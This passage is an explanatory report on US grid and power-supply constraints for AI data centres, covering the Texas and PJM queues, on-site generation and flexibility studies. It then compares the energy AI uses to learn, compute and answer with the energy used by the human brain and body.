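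Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests to connect to the grid made since 2000, though these were mostly for power plants. If each project had an independent 72% chance of dropping out, the chance that five in a row went ahead would be 0.28⁵, or about 0.2%, so the sixth in line could expect a restudy. Grid operators now often study projects in groups, because one withdrawal changes a group's results much less.

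Many requests for grid connections are speculative. Some developers apply before they have a customer, and some apply in several places for one project. Long waits make this worse by giving developers a reason to apply early.

The median power plant connected to the grid in 2023 had waited 55 months, compared with less than 20 months in 2005. Newer requests may move faster. A federal official said in October 2026 that a power plant could now get through the connection process in 375 days at best and two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). Comparable figures for data centres are scarce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then says it can't deliver until 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers won't arrive sooner.

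### The Texas queue

ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, has never had to meet demand much above 90 GW. The early figures below come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). ERCOT's chief executive gave the April figure to the state senate and said about 87% of the load was data centres (Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*). The August figure is from *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026).

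| Date | Large customers asking to connect |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| April 2026 | 410 GW |
| August 2026 | 474 GW |

Most of this demand will never appear. A company could join the queue by filling in an information form (Texas Tribune, 2026). In June 2026 the state approved a new process under which ERCOT studies large customers in batches. Many projects that had already completed a study would keep the capacity allocated in that study, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

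Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in the queue on 3 August, before ERCOT could study the first batch, called Batch Zero. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day, along with approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. He wanted to know how data centres would affect the grid, household bills and water supplies, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

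The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, which Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reported as the end of the freeze. ERCOT's separate pause had not been publicly lifted by late November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, so developers could get a permit to build but not a grid connection. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised to rein in new construction.

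ERCOT kept sorting the queue during the pause, and its September results show how much of it was thin:

| ERCOT's provisional group | Projects | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity kept from earlier work | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| To study in Batch Zero | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The groups add up to 497 GW, more than the August total, so the two counts can't cover exactly the same requests. Even the safest group equals nearly three-quarters of Texas's record demand.

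### The mid-Atlantic shortfall

The main obstacle in Texas is getting permission, whereas PJM has too few power plants. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between New Jersey, Chicago and North Carolina, an area that includes the data centres of northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plants, and customers willing to cut their use, commit to being available in a future year. It measures these commitments in unforced capacity, which is a plant's rated output reduced for the risk that it won't be available when needed.

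The July 2026 auction covered the year from June 2028. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the grid needed 156,013 MW and secured 149,182 MW, a shortfall of 6,831 MW. This left a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. PJM sets the target so that it should run short on only one day in ten years. Missing it means PJM would have to operate with more risk, though blackouts wouldn't necessarily follow.

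The previous auction had fallen short by almost as much. Between the two auctions, PJM raised its forecast of peak load by 1,375 MW, largely because of big new customers. The higher forecast added about 1,290 MW to the capacity it needed. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied 525 MW, about two-fifths of that increase. Most of the other changes between the auctions came from revised estimates of how reliable the existing plants are.

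The auction price reached the regulators' cap of $325 per megawatt per day. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in PJM's simulation the price without the cap was $554.72. A higher price would not have closed the gap, because PJM left only 1,277 MW of offers unbought, less than a fifth of the shortfall. PJM acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment in later years, but it held this auction only 23 months before the capacity was due, too short a time to build a large gas plant.

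PJM's remedy is a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale power market, accepted much of the design in September but then suspended the plan until the end of February 2027, mainly over who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The new plants would not have to be running until the year starting in June 2032.

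### Transformers, turbines and dependable capacity

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for a gas turbine at three to four years, up from about 18 months. The wait is the same for the transformers that raise a power plant's voltage for the transmission lines. Developing a gas plant used to take about two years but now takes at least four, and the most efficient type can take six. Ontiveros and colleagues therefore expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027.

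Solar farms and batteries are each growing by more than 20 GW a year, but grid operators can count only on what a plant is likely to supply when power is scarcest. All solar panels stop generating at sunset, so each new solar farm contributes less to meeting the evening peak than the one before. Additional batteries also become less useful, because once a grid has enough four-hour batteries, the remaining shortages last longer than four hours.

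After these discounts, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States adds about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all customers. Data centres alone are adding 21 GW of demand. They expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts to companies in this market, and other counts of new capacity are higher. The United States added 58 GW of summer capacity ahead of summer 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting* (2026). That figure probably counts a larger share of solar and battery capacity, and it may not subtract plants that closed.

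### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power comes from a plant on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Some sites keep a grid connection and use their own plant for part of the load, or only until the full connection arrives. Others have no grid connection.

Power equipment makers hold firm orders for 75 GW of on-site power plants for AI sites, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Buyers ordered about 20 GW of that in the second quarter of 2026. On-site plants will power only about 3 GW of computing equipment by the end of the year, so nearly all of these projects are still unproven.

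A power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of computing equipment typically costs about $5 billion. By Patel's figures, that equipment rents for $10–13 billion a year. If the plant lets the site open five or six months sooner, the extra rent roughly covers the plant's cost.

| Source | Rough cost per gigawatt | How soon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | $5 billion for a whole off-grid plant | After 2030 for a new order, a few years at most for a resold one | Air permits and pipelines |
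| Gas engines | Similar | Many sites aim for 2027–28 | Air permits and electricians |
| Fuel cells | Usually more than engines | Similar, with quicker permits | Little experience at this scale |
| Batteries | $100 million for each hour stored | Often within a year | They store power but don't make it |
| Solar with batteries | About $6 billion | One to two years | Land, and long cloudy spells |
| Restarted reactors | About $2 billion | Several years | Only three under way |

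Turbine makers have sold out until after 2030, partly because utilities want the same machines. Some buyers resell their places in the queue. One place sold for 16% above the factory price, or 46% above with all costs included.

Utilities rarely buy gas engines, so engine makers can serve data centres sooner. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can supply at least 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The extra capacity can power cooling and cover for engines under repair.

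Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less pollution. Texas authorised one 560 MW fuel-cell plant within four weeks, for a $900 fee. That doesn't mean the plant will be built, since a developer can get such a permit without a tenant or a gas supply.

The solar and battery figures are rough estimates. A solar farm averages about a quarter of its rated output, so a constant gigawatt needs at least 4 GW of panels, or $4 billion at $1 a watt. Sixteen hours of battery storage at $100 per kilowatt-hour adds $1.6 billion. Getting through a cloudy week would take far more panels and batteries, or a backup gas plant. Off-grid solar also has trouble shutting off short circuits. An engine or turbine supplies a surge of five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breakers, but the inverters for solar panels and batteries supply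 at most about twice their normal current.

Constellation estimated in 2024 that restarting the 835 MW Crane reactor in Pennsylvania would cost $1.6 billion. That is cheap for so much capacity, but the three US reactors now being revived (Crane, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa) would together supply only a little over 2 GW. All three needed some form of transfer of grid connection rights. Duane Arnold took over rights from a solar plant, and Crane from a plant that burned gas and oil.

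### Air permits and pipelines

A gas plant that could emit more than 250 US tons a year of one pollutant needs a full review, which can take years. The important pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides. Holbrook and colleagues assume a clean plant that emits 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour:

$$250{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times 0.10\ \text{g/kWh} \approx 219\ \text{tonnes} \approx 241\ \text{US tons}.$$

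A 250 MW plant therefore stays just under the limit, while a gigawatt plant emits nearly four times the limit. The limit is 25 tons around Dallas and Houston, where the air is worse, and a plant of about 26 MW would reach it.

The developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico applied in November 2025 for permits for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under the 250-ton threshold. The proposed limit for one was 248.9 tons. The state's environment department found limits that close to the threshold unenforceable, so the developer lowered both to 245. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

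But in August the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings. The pipeline for the site also missed its August 2026 start date. Its builder now aims for February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028.

State rules on air permits differ a great deal. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line from Memphis, in Mississippi, which let it run turbines for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court.

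### Sudden swings in load

A training site's power use drops each time its chips pause to exchange results, then rises again. At xAI's first Memphis site, power use jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. These swings twist the shafts of turbines and generators and wear them out. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Low load is also a problem, since most modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above about half their rated output.

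The swings are harder to manage off the grid, where no other power plants can share them. Fuel cells respond slowly, so they need supercapacitors, devices that store a little energy and release it quickly. Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW of fuel cells might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, and the largest comparable installation so far has 58 MW.

On the public grid, the bigger danger is that many data centres disconnect at once. When a fault on a distant line makes the voltage dip, the sites switch to their own batteries and generators to protect the computers, which leaves the grid with too much power. This happened several times in 2024 and 2025, with more than a gigawatt disconnecting each time, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The load disappears within seconds, too fast for operators to respond by hand, and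 its sudden return can also cause problems.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, recommended better practices in September 2025. Companies' replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious type of alert, which requires seven actions covering how companies model, test, monitor and protect connections to these sites, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

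### Cutting use for a few hours a year

Utilities build grids to meet demand during a few peak hours. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity was idle half the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University studied in 2025 how much new load the existing grid could carry if the new customers used less power during those peaks.

They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They assumed that each region could supply, in any hour, as much power as it had already supplied at its seasonal peak. They then added a constant new load until the cuts needed to stay under that peak reached a chosen share of the new customers' yearly energy. In simplified form, with $D_h$ for demand in hour $h$, $P$ for the peak and $c$ for the share given up, they found the new load $L$ for which

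$$\sum_h \max(0,\ D_h + L - P) = c \times 8{,}760 \times L.$$

| Energy given up | New load the grids could carry | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to losing 22 hours at full power. In the study, this loss is spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load. The rent for a gigawatt over 22 hours is around $30 million, far less than the cost of opening late.

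The 76 GW estimate equals more than three years of data centre growth at the 2026 rate, but it is probably too high. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines, so some of the headroom may be in places where no data centre could use it. They also assumed that plants could run at peak output in every season, although operators use spring and autumn for repairs. NERC's 2026 summer assessment found that the risk of shortages was growing in those months.

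Other critics have asked whether the power cuts would be spread out or come all at once. If they came in short bursts, a four-hour battery costing about $400 million per gigawatt could cover most of them with no loss of computing. If they all came in one freezing week, the data centre would have to shut down or run generators, and a 22-hour battery would cost about $2.2 billion. The study's average cut lasts about two hours, but an operator has to plan for the longest one.

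Training can pause without much harm, but inference is harder to interrupt because people still want answers during a heatwave. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, a newsletter essay that draws on Norris's work, accepts that AI services might slow down at such times and argues that the tradeoff is well worth it. Some companies already tolerate more interruption than this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and aim for 99% uptime, which allows for 88 hours a year without power. A power cut with a few hours' warning should be easier to handle than an unexpected failure.

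Grid operators are starting to require this kind of flexibility. PJM's board proposed curtailing data centres during shortages (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). Texas has let two data centres each share a site with an existing power plant, provided they cut their use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT. The plants must then send their full output to the grid.

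### Local opposition

In several places the obstacle to new data centres is political opposition rather than the grid. New York imposed a year-long ban on data centres above 50 MW in 2026, and Amazon abandoned four planned data centres in northern Virginia after protests. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). The county has one of the densest clusters of data centres in the world. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and it won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

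Opponents of data centres complain about water, noise, air pollution and electricity bills, and the complaint about bills is the most relevant to the grid. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That estimate was preliminary, and the monitor has campaigned for data centres to buy their power separately.

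When a county refuses a project, the developer usually moves it elsewhere. State action applies to a larger area and is harder to avoid. Texas matters most, because developers have relied on its cheap gas and quick permits to get around delays in other states.

### Can AI companies simply buy their way out?

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than almost everyone thinks, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute and buyers can pay a large premium for it. Tripling an electricity price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would add only 10–14% to the yearly rent for a gigawatt of AI compute. The grid operator PJM's planned purchase of new plants has a price cap of $555 per megawatt per day, which is about $200 million a year for a gigawatt, or 2% of the rent.

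The 75 GW of orders for on-site plants suggests that buyers agree. When turbines sold out, they turned to engines and fuel cells. The argument is weaker in the short term. PJM's auction found hardly any extra capacity for sale at any price two years ahead, and Oracle could not pay for a quicker court decision or pipeline approval in New Mexico. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity to come online, partly because of labour, equipment and local opposition. Money can therefore solve most power problems within a few years, but far fewer in the next one or two.

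NERC is more worried about other users of the grid. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from 55 GW in its 2022 forecast. NERC's president, Robb (2026), told Congress that 13 of the 23 areas it studies face possible shortages in the coming decade. Its short-term warnings have become milder. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Robb said in November 2026 that the winter outlook had improved, although demand was rising in 21 of the 23 areas.

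The consultancy Grid Strategies calls NERC's ten-year assessment too pessimistic. It thinks every region could meet its needs in 2030 if data centres used much less power than expected and NERC corrected several other assumptions. Recent demand growth also gives some reason to doubt the forecast. NERC expected US summer peak demand to reach about 865 GW in 2026, up from 842 GW in 2023, or 0.9% growth a year. Its ten-year forecast implies more than 2% a year.

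The energy analyst Amory Lovins went further in 2025. He argued that AI's electricity demand has limited and highly uncertain prospects for growth, and that forecasters were exaggerating it. He sees a larger danger in utilities building gas, coal and nuclear plants for data centres that never open, because other customers could end up paying for them. He would rather pair data centres with solar power, which developers can add quickly and in small steps.

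Lovins looks too sceptical about growth so far, because AI's power needs have kept rising quickly since 2025. But he was right to distrust the requests that utilities receive, since ERCOT excluded 302 GW of them from its first batch. In November 2026, Texas regulatory staff proposed a standard contract to deal with the financial risk. A large customer would pay the full cost of its own connection, make a non-refundable contribution towards transmission equipment and owe a minimum bill based on the power it had reserved.

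## The human brain as a benchmark for energy use

The human brain runs on about 20 W, so a gigawatt, which is less than the largest AI campuses now draw at full load, would power 50 million brains. People use this contrast to argue that AI is wasteful or that it has huge room to improve, but it mixes up three measures of energy use. AI uses about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain to learn and perhaps ten times as much per calculation, but often less to write a short answer.

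### Energy used to learn

A brain that draws 20 W for 20 years uses

$$20\ \text{W} \times 20 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \approx 3.5\ \text{MWh}.$$

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 33–47 GWh, about 10,000 times as much energy as a human brain uses in 20 years. The largest runs are now bigger. A 0.5 GW run, roughly what EPRI's growth rates imply for late 2026, would use about 840 GWh in 100 days at 70% of its rated power, as much as 240,000 brains use in 20 years.

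In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT boss criticized after controversial AI efficiency comments*.

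Food powers the whole body, which uses about 100 W in an adult. Raising a person also takes energy for farming, heating and transport. An average American uses roughly 80 MWh of primary energy (the energy in fuels before conversion) a year for all purposes.

| What the comparison counts | Energy over 20 years | Llama's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The brain | 3.5 MWh | 9,000–13,000 |
| The whole body | 17.5 MWh | 1,900–2,700 |
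| Everything an average American uses | 1,600 MWh | 20–30 |

Even the most generous row leaves Llama's training ahead, and a 0.5 GW run would use over 500 times as much as the American.

Counting the energy used during human evolution would reverse the result, but evolution didn't do the same job as training. If 100 billion people each ran a 20 W brain for 30 years, they used about 530,000 TWh, enough to train Llama 11 million times. Yet the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to set the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion or more connections one by one. Evolution supplied a body and a way of learning, and each person still has to learn a language from scratch. Evolution's closer counterpart in AI is the research that produced today's network designs and training methods. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so a comparison that counts evolution for humans should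 count it for AI too.

A better defence of AI is that developers train a model once and then copy it. Spread over 100 million users, the 47 GWh used to train Llama comes to 0.47 kWh each. That training used as much energy as the brains of about 13,000 people growing up, or the bodies of about 2,700, so a model that did the work of more people than that would have taken less energy to train than those people used growing up. But developers usually replace a model within a year or two, whereas a person can work for 40 years.

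Models also learn from far more words than people do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. Someone who hears and reads 15,000 words a day, which is a guess, takes in 110 million by the age of 20. Llama therefore used 10,000 times as much energy as the brain on 100,000 times as many words, or about a tenth as much energy per word, although the brain also learned to see, walk and get on with people. The brain seems to use less energy to learn mostly because it needs far fewer examples, which suggests that it has better learning methods at least as much as better hardware.

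### Calculations per watt

The brain's computing speed has to be estimated. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts for the work, which was published by the funder Open Philanthropy.

His main method counts signals. The brain has about 100 billion nerve cells (neurons), which send electrical pulses called spikes to one another through connections called synapses. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Each receives perhaps 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Spikes cost energy, and one study calculated that an average of 1.8 a second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. The simplest model of a spike's effect is one addition, because the spike raises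 or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a set amount. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover learning and the more complicated chemistry:

$$(10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{15}) \times (0.1\ \text{to}\ 1) \times (1\ \text{to}\ 100) = 10^{13}\ \text{to}\ 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

Calculating when each neuron fires gives a similar range.

| Method | How it works | Result, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
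| Counting signals | Multiply synapses, spikes and FLOP per spike | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Matching a function | Scale up an image-recognition program to the size of the brain | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing communication | Scale up from how supercomputers balance data traffic and arithmetic | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | Divide 20 W by the least energy needed to erase a bit | At most 7 × 10²¹ |

The methods share much of their uncertainty. In the image-recognition estimate, Carlsmith had to guess what fraction of the visual cortex does the same job as the program, and he says he more or less invented the largest correction factor. The signal count could also be far too low. One group needed a large neural network to imitate a single cortical neuron closely, and running a network like that for every neuron would take 10²¹ FLOP/s.

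The estimate of the brain's computing could also be far too high. Someone who didn't understand Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip, might count one FLOP for every transistor at every tick of its clock. They would get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a chip that does 10¹⁴. The same mistake with neurons would overstate how much computing the brain does.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both are estimates of what would be enough with the right software, and a more efficient program might need less. Dividing by the brain's 20 W gives 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per watt for the lower figure and 5 × 10¹⁹ for the higher. Nvidia's Blackwell B300 peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s on 1,400 W, or 3.6 × 10¹² per watt.

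| If the brain's work takes | Brain, FLOP/s per watt | Compared with the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | The chip is 7 times better |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | The brain is 14 times better |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | The brain is 1,400 times better |

The comparison counts only the energy used by the chip and the brain themselves. If the chip's total also includes its server, network and cooling, the brain's should include the rest of the body. The middle estimate of the gap then shrinks from a factor of 14 to about 7. But the chip's figure assumes peak performance, and training runs typically reach only 30–40% of that, which would widen the gap again to around 20.

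Comparing FLOP/s also leaves out memory, where the brain's energy advantage is much larger. At one byte per synapse, Carlsmith's rough assumption, the brain stores 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Holding that in the fast memory of B300s would take 350 to 3,500 chips and 0.5 to 5 MW, at least 25,000 times the brain's power. Nobody knows whether a machine would need that much memory to match a person. If it did, comparing FLOP/s alone would greatly understate the brain's energy advantage.

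### Energy per finished task

Published estimates of the energy a chatbot uses per answer used to vary widely, mostly because researchers counted different equipment. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), for example, puts the median text request to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 Wh, counting accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. The figure for the active accelerators alone is 0.10 Wh.

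*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates and adjusts them to include the server and the data centre's overheads. After adjustment, five independent estimates for ordinary chat agree within a factor of 1.8. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* finds a median of 0.31 Wh, close to Bahi's 0.34 Wh. The widely repeated 2023 figure of 3 Wh is about ten times too high for current systems.

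The table converts Bahi's estimates into the time that a person could run on the same energy.

| Work | AI energy (range) | Brain alone, 20 W | Whole body, 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to an agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
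| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

If a person would need ten minutes to write the short answer, their brain would use 3.3 Wh, ten times as much as the chatbot, and their whole body would use 17 Wh. The comparison is less clear for agents. An agent uses more energy than a person's body on a job that takes the person an hour, but less on a job that takes them a full day. A developer's body uses 800 Wh in an eight-hour day, so the coding agents would have to do nearly three people's work to use less energy than those people's bodies.

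Agents use more energy because they take many steps and reread their record of the work at each one. One of the analyses in Bahi's database assumes 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million new tokens read and 39 Wh per million tokens reread from the cache. In an invented task, an agent takes 100 steps and rereads 30,000 tokens at each, and in total it reads 30,000 new tokens and writes 10,000. At the assumed rates, rereading uses 117 Wh, writing 20 Wh and reading new tokens 12 Wh. Rereading is nearly four-fifths of the total of about 150 Wh, but no provider discloses how much energy it actually takes.

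Agents also use hardware less efficiently. In tests on Blackwell GPUs, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a server kept full of requests. The GPUs sat idle while the agent's tools ran, and each read of the model's weights served one user instead of many. A busy provider would use less energy per token by running other customers' requests during the gaps.

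The agent figures are the weakest in the table. They come from two people's own usage logs, and their estimates for a single coding session, 41 and 600 Wh, differ 15-fold. One of the two is the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, whose article Skeptical Science reprinted as *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He was puzzled that the figures per request were so small when the industry's totals were so large, and agents explain part of the difference. Google's figure is also a median, so a minority of very long requests barely affects it, however much energy they use.

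Altman argued that the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI had "probably" caught up. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'* objected that he was counting the person's whole upbringing but not the model's training. Counting both changes the comparison little. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between answering users and research, including training, so each watt-hour spent on answers adds about one more for research. A person's upbringing takes 17.5 MWh, which spread over 80,000 working hours adds about 220 Wh to the 100 Wh the body uses each hour. With these additions, a short answer takes 0.7 Wh from the AI and 53 Wh from a person writing for ten minutes. The agent's 150 Wh becomes 300 Wh, or just under an hour of a person's work. Altman was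 right about short answers, but the evidence on agents is too thin to say.

Many of the replies rejected the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, a technology executive, did not want to see technology equated with a human being. The Poke's *Uber tech bro Sam Altman said humans consumed so much more energy* (2026) collected others, including one that accused Altman of treating people as "inefficient meat computers". According to Antena 3's *Declaraţia ciudată a lui Sam Altman care ne arată cum gândesc miliardarii*, the magazine Futurism argued that the energy spent on raising people at least keeps civilisation running. Futurism also asked why AI companies don't publish their energy bills if AI is so efficient.

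A person's body uses 100 W whether or not they are writing, so a chatbot that saves them ten minutes saves none of the 17 Wh their body uses in that time. It can save only the energy used for the work itself, such as the 5 Wh that a 30 W laptop uses in ten minutes. The chatbot would save most of that if the person switched the laptop off, but in practice most people would use the time for something else, and total energy use would rise.

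A fair comparison also requires equivalent work. If an agent succeeds half the time, each finished task takes twice the energy of a single attempt, and someone has to spend time checking the results. Energy per answer has been falling, which favours AI. Google's median request used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, though developers have since moved towards longer reasoning and agents.

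By Bahi's scaling rule, if a billion people each use *E* watt-hours of AI a day, the average power draw is *E*/24 gigawatts. Twenty short answers per person per day would take 0.3 GW, compared with 20 GW for a billion human brains. Adding ten agent tasks per person would take 63 GW, about as much as all the world's data centres are expected to average in 2026.

### Why chips use more energy

Moving data, such as reading numbers from HBM, uses the most energy. Fetching a 16-bit number from off-chip memory takes over 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic circuit uses on it, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The brain avoids much of this data movement because it stores its memories largely in the strengths of its synapses, which also process the signals.

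A chip reuses a limited number of arithmetic units over a billion times a second, and it must keep supplying them with different numbers. The brain has 100 trillion or more synapses and uses each about once a second or less. This makes it slow, but it has little need to move stored numbers around.

Memory speed limits how fast a model writes tokens, which takes 77–91% of the time it spends on a request, according to *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026). The Blackwell tests also suggest this, because capping each GPU's power anywhere from 400 to 600 W did not slow a reasoning workload, although a 300 W cap did.

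The clock also increases energy use, because many chips carry out every scheduled operation, including multiplications by zero that can't change the answer. The chipmaker Cerebras has estimated that this wastes 50–98% of the multiplications in AI work. A synapse that receives no spike does little, although the brain still uses energy to keep its cells alive and charged.

Chips also run at a higher voltage than neurons, about 0.7 V compared with about 0.1 V for a neuron's spike. The energy lost in charging and discharging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so this difference alone means a chip loses about 50 times as much energy on the same wire.

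Engineers can't simply lower the voltage, because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, lowering its voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current at most tenfold. Near the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Errors and leakage would then waste more energy than the lower voltage saved. Some circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 V, but they run slowly at that voltage, and some engineers think practical devices need at least 0.5 V.

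Digital chips also need many more transistors to compute exactly. Carlsmith cites an estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit, but only four to eight in an analogue one, which represents numbers as continuous currents. Analogue circuits are noisier and harder to make consistent. The brain tolerates noise, and many of its synapses fail to transmit a large share of the spikes that reach them.

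### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit forces two possible states into one, which reduces disorder inside the computer. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear elsewhere, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J},$$

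where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, here 300 kelvin, or roughly room temperature. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the ln 2. Their limits are too uncertain for this to matter.) At body temperature the value is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J, so a 20 W brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

| | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
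|---|---|---|
| B300, one 8-bit operation at peak | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ J | 100 million |
| Brain, if it does 10¹⁵ operations a second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 7 million |

The table overstates how far chips are from the limit, because one multiplication erases many bits. The most efficient of today's digital multipliers erases about 512 bits when multiplying 8-bit numbers. After adjusting for this, the B300 is about 200,000 times above the limit. Carlsmith's general figure for chips is 100,000 to a million times the limit per bit erased.

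The brain may be no closer to the thermodynamic minimum than chips are. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study that found that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for each bit they handle. One spike in the cortex takes 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times *kT*. The brain's lower energy per operation therefore probably comes from doing fewer, simpler steps for each useful result, not from working near the physical limit. The machinery that builds proteins in cells comes much closer, using only about ten times the minimum.

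Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Carlsmith calculates that such a machine would have to be about a billion times more efficient than the V100 to do a FLOP with less energy than the minimum needed to erase one bit.

### How much further chips can improve

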